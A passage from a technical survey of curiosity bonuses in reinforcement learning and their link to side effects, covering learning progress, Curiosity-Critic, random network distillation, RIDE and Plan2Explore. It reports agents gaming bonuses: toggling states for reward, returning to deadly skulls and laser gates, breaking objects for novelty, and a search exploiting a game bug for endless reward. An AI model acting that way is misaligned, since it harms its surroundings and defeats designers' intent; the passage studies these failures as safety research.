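The television and the laser marks both produce persistent errors, but for different reasons. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four sources of prediction error:

- The model has seen too little similar data. This is epistemic uncertainty.
- The outcome is random. This is aleatoric uncertainty.
- The model lacks necessary information or is too simple to represent the answer.
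- Training has failed to find the best answer that the model could represent.

Prediction error is useful as an exploration bonus only when it comes from a shortage of data. But the bonus depends on the total error, so the agent can get just as large a bonus when the error comes from randomness or a weak model.

The source of a prediction error can matter a great deal to an overseer. Suppose half the vases in a building have a hairline crack and break at the slightest touch, while the others survive. If an agent's camera is too coarse to show the cracks, breakage seems random to it, and practice won't improve its predictions. A person who can see the cracks, or an agent with a better camera, could predict every breakage.

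### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber's remedy in 1991 was to reward the agent when its model improves. Let e(s, a | θₜ) be the error on a transition before the model trains on it, and e(s, a | θₜ₊₁) the error on the same transition afterwards. The original bonus and a simple version of the remedy are:

Raw error: r = e(s, a | θₜ)

One-step improvement: r = e(s, a | θₜ) − e(s, a | θₜ₊₁)

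Schmidhuber used a separate network to estimate how reliable the model's predictions were, and rewarded the agent for changes in that estimate. He tested the design in a world of 100 states that responded partly at random. The model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored randomly.

An agent can also learn where to expect progress. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* gives an example in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise. An agent rewarded for improvement learns to open the next red box, even though it has never seen what is inside.

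Improvement after one training step is a noisy measure of learning progress. After training on a single random image, a model usually predicts that image a little better, which looks like progress even though the next image will be different. Two recent methods deal with this by training a second network to estimate errors.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues call their method Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation, and the logarithm of its mean squared error is ε. The other, g, looks at the current observation and action and estimates what ε would have been before the predictor's latest update. The bonus is the difference:

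r = g(o, a) − ε

Because g is trained on many past errors, it gives an average. They proved that comparing two individual errors instead can produce a negative bonus even when the model has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions that include Gaussian noise, they also proved that their bonus is zero exactly when the model gains no information, and otherwise at least proportional to the information gained. This is only a lower limit, so a large bonus does not guarantee that the model has learned much.

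In a simple test, an image of the digit 0 always led to the same image, while an image of the digit 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. The next test was pure exploration, run with ten random seeds in a maze with 2,176 places to visit. The agent visited an average of 1,434 places when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced its view with a random photograph. Both were the best results among the methods tested. Without noise, a rival method did best, with 1,276.

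In MountainCar, rewarding learning progress involved more of a trade-off between robustness to noise and exploration without it. The extra noise control reduced the coverage of Learning Progress Monitoring from 76.5% to 67.0%, a far smaller loss than for inverse dynamics features. But without noise, three other methods covered about 90%, compared with 76.5% for Learning Progress Monitoring.

### Curiosity-Critic

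*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from the more ambitious goal of rewarding each update for how much it improves predictions across everything the agent has experienced. Calculating this directly would mean retesting the whole history at every step, but most of the terms cancel when the improvements are added up. If the error on one transition falls from 1.0 to 0.6, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.1, the improvements are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 0.9, which is the first error minus the last. If future rewards are not discounted, the agent can therefore receive the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

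That final error is unknown, so a second network, the critic φ, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update:

r = e(s, a | θₜ) − φ(s, a)

For a random outcome, the current error and the critic's estimate converge, and the bonus disappears. The critic can learn quickly because estimating how hard an outcome is to predict is easier than predicting the outcome.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 450 squares on the left had its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each square on the right showed a new random pattern at every visit. The best possible prediction for a random pattern is ½ for every pixel, which leaves an error of √(200 × ¼), about 7.07. The agent started on the random side and took 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured the model's average error on the learnable left half, over five random seeds.

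| Bonus | Final error on the learnable half | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate for each square | 1.91 | 32% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

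The agent rewarded for raw error learned almost nothing about the predictable half. By step 400, the neural critic's estimate for the random squares was within 5% of the true noise level. An agent that moved at random also did well, but partly because the grid had no obstacles and the agent started at the border between the halves.

The time spent in each half does not fully explain the models' errors. The count-based agent spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent, yet its model had more than twice the error. The version of Curiosity-Critic with a separate estimate for each square spent only 32% of its final steps in the learnable half, but had almost the lowest error. Forgetting may be one reason, since the model trained only on its latest observation at each step. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only on this grid, so it is unclear how well it would work with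 camera images.

### What this means for side effects

An agent rewarded for raw prediction error earns too much from random consequences. Suppose a bump breaks a vase with probability p, and the features record breakage as 0 or 1. Once the model has learned p, its average squared error is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a vase that breaks half the time, about 0.01 for one that breaks once in a hundred bumps, and 0 for one that always breaks. In the long run, the agent therefore earns about 25 times as much from bumping the first vase as from bumping the second, and nothing from bumping the third.

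Rewarding progress removes the incentive to keep smashing things just because the results are random. This helps in a simulator or a building with many vases, but the agent may still break several while learning, and in a room that doesn't reset, even the first breakage is permanent.

The same change can also leave gaps in the model. If one bump in a thousand breaks the vase, an agent that bumps it 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it break. In that case, the model will have correctly predicted an intact vase every time, so there is no error or progress to reward. The agent then has no reason to keep investigating, even though its model doesn't include the harm. If the vase does break once, the agent gets a large bonus for an event it can't easily repeat.

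A similar problem arises with harms that are too complicated for the model to learn. Bhaskara and Wang note that their critic's estimate includes any error that the model cannot reduce in practice, even if a better model could. They consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, and it probably is for overall accuracy. But it means the agent stops exploring a harmful consequence that is too hard for its current model, just as it stops watching static.

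Neither error nor progress measures how much a consequence matters to anyone. On the 200-pixel grid, a screen of static produces a squared error of about 50 even with the best prediction, while a one-pixel warning light can add at most 1. A progress bonus would favour the light if the model could learn when it comes on, but it would favour a harmless decorative lamp just as much. Schmidhuber explicitly sets aside the possibility that "curiosity may kill the cat" and assumes that explaining the agent's experience is worthwhile in itself.

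### Learning the probability of a random harm

A model can learn how likely an accident is, which is useful even if it can't predict each one. If a vase has broken in 10 out of 100 bumps, the model can estimate the risk at about 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Schmidhuber describes a bonus from 1995 that suits this kind of learning because it rewards the agent according to how much a new observation changes the model's probabilities for what will happen next. The agent has a reason to keep bumping the vase until it has a good estimate of the risk, and then the bonus fades.

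Whether a model learns these probabilities depends on what it predicts. A model trained on squared error learns the average outcome. If a feature is 1 for a broken vase and 0 for an intact one, that average is the probability that the vase breaks, but in an image it may be a blur of a whole vase and a broken one. Averages also don't show how events are related. Suppose a push always knocks over exactly one of two vases at random, or knocks over both half the time and neither the rest of the time. The average for each vase is ½ in both cases. A model that predicts a full probability distribution can represent the difference, and Bhaskara and Wang note that their method could work with one.

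An overseer could also check the error estimates before the agent acts, because both g and the critic φ need only the current situation and the proposed action. A high estimate from a trained critic would be evidence that the model cannot reliably predict the action's result. It would not show whether the possible results include a broken vase or only a change of television channel, and the overseer would get no warning of a rare harm that the agent had never encountered. As in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the policy receives only the bonus, so even an accurate estimate of a 10% risk would not make the agent more careful.

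## Random network distillation: seeking rare states without predicting consequences

Bonuses for learning progress handle randomness by estimating how much of a prediction error will go away with more training. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids most of the problem by having the network predict something other than what happens next. The agent still earns a bonus for prediction error.

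### A prediction problem without actions

RND uses two neural networks. Each takes in a picture of the environment and outputs a list of numbers. The first network, the target f, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor f̂, learns to copy the target's output. Each step of training works like this:

1. The policy chooses an action and the environment returns a new observation, x′.
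2. Both networks process x′.
3. The agent receives the bonus ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖², the squared difference between their outputs.
4. The predictor trains to reduce that difference, and the policy trains on the bonus together with any task reward.

The target gives each picture an arbitrary but fixed code. The predictor gets the code right for pictures like those it has trained on and wrong for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training a predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of a second digit. The error on new images of the second digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. A perfect training method could in principle make the predictor copy the target on every picture, which would eliminate the bonus even for new ones, but ordinary training did not generalize that far.

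RND's predictor guesses the target's output for the next state "given the next state itself", as OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* puts it. Unlike the forward model in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the predictor receives the result of the action but not the action. It also gets only one video frame, while the policy gets the last four, so it cannot compare frames to tell which way an enemy is moving.

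In the 50-square room, a picture of a broken vase is unfamiliar and probably earns a bonus. The bonus would be the same if a cat had knocked the vase over. After enough breakages, the predictor matches the target on pictures of shards and the bonus fades. The predictor can then have zero error without containing any information about which action breaks a vase.

RND may respond to small damage that other methods miss. Before an image reaches the two networks, the program subtracts each pixel's mean, divides by that pixel's standard deviation and limits the result to between −5 and 5. A pixel in a quiet corner of the room rarely changes, so its standard deviation is small and even a faint shard there can produce a large input. How much that input changes the target network's output depends on the network's random weights.

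RND also removes the endless bonus that a forward model's errors produce when shards scatter at random. If each of eight squares may or may not hold a shard, there are 256 possible pictures, and RND's predictor can learn the target output for all of them. But a television that never repeats a picture can keep showing ones the predictor hasn't learned, so OpenAI's claim that RND is immune to the noisy-TV problem is too strong. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) note in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that RND can go on treating random observations as novel.

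### Montezuma's Revenge

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding deadly obstacles. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. An agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

Burda and colleagues compared RND with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation's random features. These were the average final scores on four of the six games they tried:

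| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | −3 |
| No bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward-dynamics bonus | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-dynamics bonus was worse than no bonus. Its agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so near a doorway the model could not predict which room the agent would be in next. This was an instance of the noisy-TV problem in an almost deterministic game. RND's bonus at the doorway soon shrinks because both rooms are familiar.

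The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even without task reward, RND agents consistently found more than half the rooms. But they rarely learned to plan ahead. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To get through the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. Using up a key is irreversible, but the bonus gave RND agents too little incentive to save one, so they found this strategy only by chance.

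Mhammedi and Cohan have since scored far higher on Montezuma's Revenge, averaging 196,312 with a best run of 263,111. Their search runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions and repeatedly restarts failed copies from the most promising position. It ranks positions by score and uses RND error to break ties. A second stage then trains a policy from the best routes. Without the RND error, the search did not finish the first level.

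The search depends on saving and restoring the game at any point. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested an agent that learns from one continuous stream of play. It did better on Montezuma's Revenge than the other agents they compared, but they report that all of these agents still struggle on a set of ten hard Atari games, and none scored above zero in Pitfall!.

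### Skulls, laser gates and vanishing bridges

Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus during the first episode in which an RND agent picked up a torch, and numbered the notable spikes. Four came when the agent lost a life, eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy, and others when it passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. This is a single, unusually successful episode, but it shows that losing a life and picking up an object can both raise the bonus, because both are rare.

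They also noticed that once an agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous things. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly.

Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. This is plausible, and the danger itself could also help keep them rare. An agent can stand on a safe ledge for a thousand steps, while a jump over a skull lasts only a few. If the jump fails, the agent may have to travel back before it can try again, which adds more images of safe places to its data.

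But all three examples also involve things that move or change. A skull and a jumping figure can appear in many combinations of positions, so they offer more new pictures than an empty ledge, even if the skull were harmless. Comparing the skull with a harmless moving object would help separate the two explanations, but Burda and colleagues don't report such a test, or how often the agents died while playing this way. The observation is good evidence that agents learned to seek out dangerous situations, but weaker evidence that danger itself attracted them.

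### What a game over costs

In ordinary training, the agent's expected reward stops at the end of an episode. Burda and colleagues let the bonus keep counting after a game over, because the agent can still find new things in the next game. In their example, Alice attempts a tricky move to reach what may be a secret room. If nothing after a game over counted, she might be too cautious to try. But if she fails, she loses only the time it takes to replay familiar parts of the game.

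In a simplified example, an agent at the edge of explored territory earns a bonus of c at every step while it stays alive. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future bonuses are worth c/(1 − 0.99) = 100c. After a game over, it needs T steps to get back and earns nothing on the way, so its future bonuses are worth 0.99ᵀ × 100c. The agent can then attempt a jump that doubles the bonus rate if it succeeds and ends the game if it fails.

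| What follows a game over | Value after failing | Chance of success needed to justify the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing counts | 0 | 50% |
| 300 familiar steps | 4.9c | 49% |
| 50 familiar steps | 60.5c | 28% |
| 20 familiar steps | 81.8c | 15% |

The agent should accept an 85% chance of a game over when the way back is short, but when it is long, the agent should be almost as careful as if nothing after death counted.

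This helps to explain why curious agents, like the one in Super Mario Bros., often avoid dying even though nothing punishes them for it. In the study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues kept counting bonuses from one game to the next, and wrote that death is then "to be avoided only if it is boring". Death usually was boring, because it sent the agent back to the familiar beginning. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, losing the last life replaced a complicated pattern of bricks with the familiar full wall, so the agent tried to stay alive. Those agents earned bonuses for forward-prediction error, but the same reasoning applies to RND.

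RND agents trained without task reward found more rooms when the bonus continued past a game over. With task reward, the increase was smaller, and average scores were similar whether or not the bonus continued.

The task reward still stopped at game over. Otherwise, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again. The cutoff gives the agent a second reason to stay alive, but only while it expects more task reward. Once it has collected everything it knows how to get, it loses little from a game over except the time needed to get back. This may partly explain why the games with skulls began at that point.

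The deterrent also protects only the agent. Breaking a vase doesn't send the agent anywhere, and it makes the room look new. An agent could therefore learn to avoid dying and still break the objects around it.

### Later measurements of risk

Few experiments have followed up on the observation about the skulls. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) cite it when they describe RND agents as "risk seeking" once the easy bonuses run out, and they say that few empirical studies have examined such risks.

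Forbes and colleagues ran their own test on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent loses 100 points for falling, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for every other step. Over ten runs, agents without a bonus learned the route along the cliff to the goal, while agents with an RND bonus did not reach it. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary exploration. They had deliberately made the bonus large and slow to fade, and they say the result is not a criticism of RND. The test shows that a badly tuned novelty bonus can stop an agent from completing a task, but it doesn't show that RND draws agents to the edge. In a longer version of the grid, agents typically ended up falling whether or not they had the bonus.

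They also tested a remedy that gives the agent the bonus as usual during an episode, then subtracts the whole amount, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. They proved that this leaves the best policies for the task unchanged. A version that also subtracts the average bonus at each step brought the score back to that of agents without a bonus. The remedy would remove the lasting incentive to break a vase for novelty. The agent might still break the vase while learning, and would have no new reason to protect it if the task reward ignores it.

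Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, counted agents' deaths in a grid with lava and slippery ice. They did not test RND, and their novelty bonus used visit counts. An agent rewarded for expected improvement in its model explored most thoroughly but often died, because it kept testing the ice and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for control over its next state avoided death by staying where it started. Adding the model-improvement and control bonuses together gave more discoveries per death.

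These agents planned with a learned model of where each action leads, which RND does not provide. Having this model was not enough to keep the most curious agent out of the lava. These experiments do not show how much RND raises the rate of dangerous behaviour compared with training without a bonus.

### An alarm that sounds afterwards

The experiments clearly show that the RND bonus can lead agents to harmful states. RND agents lost lives, learned to get past deadly obstacles and then returned to them when there was no more task reward to collect. The experiments don't show that the bonus helped the agents foresee harm. As with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the policy may learn to recognize a skull as a sign of future bonuses, but that makes the agent more likely to approach it.

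An overseer can't use RND alone to predict what an action will do, because RND's predictor needs an image of the result as input. A separate world model could generate a predicted image, and RND could then measure how unfamiliar it is. That measurement could be a useful warning, but it would flag a torch as readily as a death. Designers can either add unfamiliarity as a bonus or subtract it as a penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts it to keep a language model near familiar data.

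Mhammedi and Cohan added the missing negative signal by hand. Their search treats a lost life as a dead end and discards that copy of the game, however novel its position, but only after the life is lost. The search also found an undocumented bug in which jumping from a rope onto a skull's platform uses up a key and gives a reward. The key eventually reappears, so a player can repeat the jump forever. The researchers then wrote a detector for that jump and marked it as a dead end too.

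People can use novelty to find failures on purpose. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) presents a tool that looks for novel scenarios to expose a varied set of crashes. Reaching a harmful state in a simulator can let engineers foresee it later, if someone recognizes the harm and records it.

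## Paying an agent to change things: impact-driven exploration

Random network distillation rewards an agent for rare images, whatever produced them, whereas impact-driven exploration rewards it for large changes in its surroundings. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a bonus of this second kind, which seems to be the opposite of a penalty for side effects.

### How RIDE measures impact

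RIDE has the same parts as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module: an encoder, φ, an inverse model and a forward model. The difference is the bonus, which depends on how much the features change in a step, not on how badly the forward model predicted them. For a step from state s to state s′, the bonus is

r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

The numerator is the distance between the features before and after the step. N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode, including this one.

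Without the divisor, an agent can collect the bonus by making a change and undoing it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested this in a maze of 12 rooms. The agent without the divisor went back and forth between two states and visited at most ten different states per episode, while the full version visited about 100.

Bonuses based on visit counts, prediction error or random network distillation shrink as the agent gains experience. RIDE's bonus doesn't tend to shrink, because opening a door can change the features as much the thousandth time as the first, and the visit count resets each episode. In the 12-room maze, the other three bonuses soon became very small, while RIDE's was still higher after 100 million frames.

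This makes a large difference in the 50-square room with the vase, where a count-based bonus led to at most six detours. Suppose RIDE's features record the agent's position and the vase's condition, and that a move and a breakage each change one feature by 1. An ordinary step then has an impact of 1, and a step that breaks the vase has an impact of √2, about 1.41. If the bonus again applies only at step 5 and its weight exceeds about 0.046, the agent takes the vase route in every episode for as long as training continues. Caron and colleagues want bonuses to fade partly to avoid this kind of lasting bias. RIDE's bonus lacks that protection because it is designed to keep guiding the agent late in training.

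### Doors, keys and balls

Raileanu and Rocktäschel ran most of their experiments in MiniGrid, grid-shaped puzzles whose layout changes every episode. In the simplest task, the agent had to open a series of doors to reach a goal in the farthest room. In another, it had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. In the hardest kind, the keys were hidden in boxes and balls blocked the doors. The agent got a task reward only at the end.

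The experiments compared RIDE with a count-based bonus, random network distillation (RND), the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) and an agent without a bonus, using five random seeds for each. The agent without a bonus learned none of the tasks. RIDE needed the least experience to learn each task and was the only method to solve the hardest ones, where the others earned no reward even after 100 million frames.

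The changing layouts explain much of this advantage. When the researchers used the same maze in every episode of the hardest kind of task, the agents with the count-based bonus and RND also solved it, and so did the agent without a bonus. If every maze is new, almost every state is too, so novelty gives the agent little guidance. In a test without task reward, using ten-room mazes that changed each time, RIDE explored all ten rooms, while the count-based agent got as far as the fourth, RND the third and ICM the second.

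The researchers also measured the average bonus for each type of action in a seven-room maze, over 100 episodes:

| Method | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

RIDE's bonus for opening a door was almost three times its bonus for moving forward, while the other methods rewarded both actions about equally. The evidence for other objects is weaker. In the maze with hidden keys, RIDE's average bonus was 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key or ball, and 0.0003 for other actions. Raileanu and Rocktäschel call this difference significant, but it is much smaller than the first, and the figures have only one significant digit.

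MiniGrid may also make it unusually easy for the encoder to learn to represent objects. The agent has separate actions for opening a door and for picking something up. The inverse model can often recognize these actions only from what happened to the object, so the encoder has to record that change. As with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the encoder doesn't have to record that a vase broke when a robot walked into it, because the inverse model can recognize the action from the robot's movement. The MiniGrid results therefore don't show that RIDE would detect accidental damage.

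### The box in the corner

The box-pushing room in *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows what a side-effect penalty has to distinguish. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. A box blocks the way, and the agent can push it but not pull it. Pushing it down into a corner is quicker than pushing it to the right, where the agent could still move it back. The hidden performance score includes the 10-point penalty for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals:

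| Route | Task reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box to the right | 43 | 43 |

Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the task reward and ignored whether they could move the box back.

A penalty for making the starting state unreachable doesn't solve this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent can push the box to the right and then back, but it ends up on the other side of the box. It can't return to the exact starting state after either push, so both pushes get the maximum penalty and the agent takes the quicker route.

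Relative reachability, their preferred measure, counts how many states the agent has lost:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here c is the current state, b is the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing, and the sum covers every state s. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s, however long it takes, and 0 if it can't. Pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, so it gets a larger penalty. Agents with this penalty performed almost perfectly in the box room, while agents with the simpler penalty always pushed the box into the corner.

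### One push, measured both ways

In a hypothetical example, a room is two squares deep and four squares wide. A box stands in the back row, on the second square from the left. The agent can never get behind the box to push it forward, so it stays in the back row. The box has four possible positions, and the agent can stand on any of the seven other squares, which makes 28 states.

While the box is on either of the two middle squares, the agent can walk around it and push it in either direction, so all 28 states are within reach. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, it can never move it again, and only seven states remain. Suppose RIDE's features are the row and column of the agent and of the box. On the first visit to each new state, the two measures are:

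| Action | Impact bonus | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk one square | 1.00 | 28 | 0 |
| Push the box right, to the third square | 1.41 | 28 | 0 |
| Push the box left, into the corner | 1.41 | 7 | 0.75 |

The two pushes earn the same bonus because each moves the agent and the box by one square, so only the penalty distinguishes them. Impact and lost options are therefore different quantities, and a designer could combine the bonus and the penalty. If the agent receives α times the bonus minus β times the penalty, it values the corner push less than an ordinary step when β exceeds about 0.55α. It still values the reversible push most. In principle, this would encourage the agent to handle objects in ways it can undo.

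RIDE alone gives the agent a weak reason to delay the corner push, since the agent can make fewer changes in the rest of the episode once the box is stuck. This reason disappears near the end of the episode, when the push still earns 1.41.

The simplest version of relative reachability does not penalize reversible changes. A discounted version, which gives less credit for states that take longer to reach, also penalizes some changes that the agent can undo. This can be useful if people care about delays, but it conflicts more with an impact bonus.

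Reversing the sign of an impact bonus doesn't produce a good penalty either. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested a penalty in SafeLife, a game in which an agent can disturb fragile patterns of green cells that its task reward ignores. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) had shown that agents trained only on the task reward tend to cause large side effects there. The penalty applied to every cell that differed from its initial value. It protected the green cells well in levels where little else changed, but in levels where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no task reward.

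### What a penalty can learn from exploration

The bonus and the penalty reflect changes to the box only if the representation includes it. Otherwise, both pushes earn the same bonus as an ordinary step and incur no penalty.

Calculating a penalty also requires data about what the agent can undo. Krakovna and colleagues' agent starts by assuming that no state can be reached from any other, and revises this as it observes transitions. Suppose the agent in the illustration has walked over all seven free squares but has never pushed the box. After its first push, whether harmless or harmful, it knows of no way back to those seven states, so the penalty is 7/28, or 0.25. Only after the agent has explored the other positions of the box does the penalty become 0 for the harmless push and 0.75 for the harmful one.

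An impact bonus could help here by encouraging the agent to handle the box, which supplies the missing data, but it would also encourage the agent to push the box into a corner. Krakovna and colleagues' agent didn't avoid this problem either, because it learned by trial and error, starting with completely random actions and reducing the randomness over 9,000 episodes. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* distinguishes side-effect penalties, which remove the incentive for harm from the final policy, from safe exploration, which tries to prevent harm during training.

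Turner and colleagues used random exploration to build a penalty for side effects. Their agent first took 100,000 random steps, and the resulting images trained an encoder that reduced each observation to a single number. The agent then learned to make this number large. Finally, it trained on the task with a penalty for any action that, compared with doing nothing, changed how large it could make the number. Across four SafeLife tasks, its side effects ranged from 28% to about 75% of those of an agent trained on the task reward alone.

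The trained encoder seems to have mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced it with a random formula, the penalty reduced side effects by 48% in one task but had little effect in the others. This supports the idea that exploration can provide a useful representation for a penalty, although the exploration was random and the agent received no bonus for it. The researchers add that their agent can still make harmful mistakes during training.

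An agent can also learn about reversibility from the order of events. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a network that predicts which of two observations came first. A glass is always whole before it is broken, so the network can predict the order with high confidence, which suggests that the change is irreversible. A bouncing ball goes up and down, so its order is hard to predict. The agent receives a penalty for changes that seem irreversible. In a test where walking on grass permanently spoiled it, an agent with this penalty kept to the path, while an ordinary agent took shortcuts.

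This method has trouble with changes that take a long time to undo. In Ferret's example from the box-pushing game Sokoban, the agent needs 17 actions to reverse one push. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for comparing only events within a fixed period, which can miss such long return routes. Only about 1% of actions in Sokoban are irreversible, so the network also gets few examples of them. An impact bonus might supply more, but more boxes would get stuck during training.

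### What RIDE's policy receives

Raileanu and Rocktäschel keep RIDE's features out of the policy, which learns its own representation of the environment. They also prevent the rewards from training the encoder. Otherwise, the agent could increase its bonus by spreading the features further apart without changing anything in the environment. They tried using one representation for both purposes, but it didn't work well.

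As in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the policy therefore receives the bonus but not the forward model's prediction. An overseer could run that model before the agent acts and use the distance between the predicted and current features to forecast the action's impact. In the illustration, an accurate forecast would be 1.41 for both pushes, so the overseer would know to expect a large change but not which push was permanent.

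Later work connects a similar bonus to a policy that does use a world model. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) proposes a bonus of 1/(N(s′) + N(c)), where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the same change has occurred. This bonus rewards rare changes instead of large ones. Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, added it to DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on experience simulated by its world model. They also reset the counts at random times to keep the bonus from vanishing. Over five runs, the bonus modestly increased task reward in Crafter, a survival game, but reduced it in MiniGrid. They did not measure side effects, so it is unclear whether the bonus helped the model predict damage or led the agent to cause more of it.

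### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on both an exploration bonus and a side-effect penalty, or to have counted side effects with and without an impact bonus. In one of the closest studies, Mantiuk and colleagues counted the deaths of curious agents, but not damage to their surroundings. In another, Ferret calls one version of the reversibility method "Reversibility-Aware Exploration", but that version subtracts a penalty and adds no bonus for novelty or impact.

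Raileanu and Rocktäschel acknowledge that RIDE may encourage undesirable changes. They tested this in a room with moving obstacles, where the agent could earn a large bonus by chasing them. A collision cost the agent 1 point and ended the episode, and the RIDE agent learned to avoid the obstacles. This shows that a task reward can outweigh the impact bonus when it penalizes the harm, but the experiment doesn't test side effects, which the task reward by definition leaves out. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest that future methods should learn to distinguish desirable from undesirable impact. SafeLife would be a suitable place to test such a method, because it already measures how much an agent disturbs the green cells.

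## Plan2Explore: learning a world model before the task is known

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation and RIDE give the policy a bonus after it acts, but never a prediction of what an action will do. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that instead learns a world model without any task reward and trains its exploration policy inside that model. When someone later supplies a task, the agent trains a new policy for it, again inside the model, with little or no further experience. The bonus therefore leads the agent to collect data that improve the model both policies learn from.

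### Exploring in imagination

Plan2Explore's only observations are 64-by-64-pixel images. An encoder turns each image into 1,024 numbers, the embedding h. A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, combines the embedding with the previous state and action into a compact latent state, s. The model also learns to predict the next latent state before receiving the next image. A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and training penalizes errors in the reconstruction.

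Alongside this model, Sekar and colleagues trained five small networks that each take s and an action a and predict the next embedding. The five start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they tend to give different answers in unfamiliar situations. The bonus is ensemble disagreement, the variance of their predictions. For one number in the embedding, this is

D(s, a) = ¼ Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

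where μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average of the five. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. The world model and the five predictors train on all the data so far.
2. The exploration policy acts inside the world model, starting from latent states the agent has really visited, and earns the disagreement at each imagined step.
3. The policy trains to increase the total disagreement it expects over future steps.
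4. The policy acts in the real environment, which adds new data.

If an agent can compute its bonus only after visiting a place, the bonus draws it back to places that were new last time. Plan2Explore can instead head for a place it has never visited, because its world model predicts that the five networks will disagree there. Sekar and colleagues compared it with a version that could plan only one step beyond its past data. After a million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps of practice on each task, Plan2Explore averaged 644 points over eight tasks and the restricted version averaged 259.

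The model's predictions shape the policy during training, but when the policy acts in the environment, it maps the current latent state directly to an action without comparing imagined futures. An overseer could compare them by running the model forward with the policy's intended actions and turning the predicted states into images with the decoder, a component the Intrinsic Curiosity Module lacks.

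### Disagreement as a measure of information

Sekar and colleagues derived the bonus from expected information gain. Let w stand for the unknown parameters of the best possible model. The information that the next embedding h′ is expected to provide about w is

I(h′; w | s, a) = H(h′ | s, a) − H(h′ | w, s, a),

where H is entropy. H(h′ | s, a) is the total uncertainty about what comes next. H(h′ | w, s, a) is what would remain if the agent already had the best model, which is the aleatoric part. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic part.

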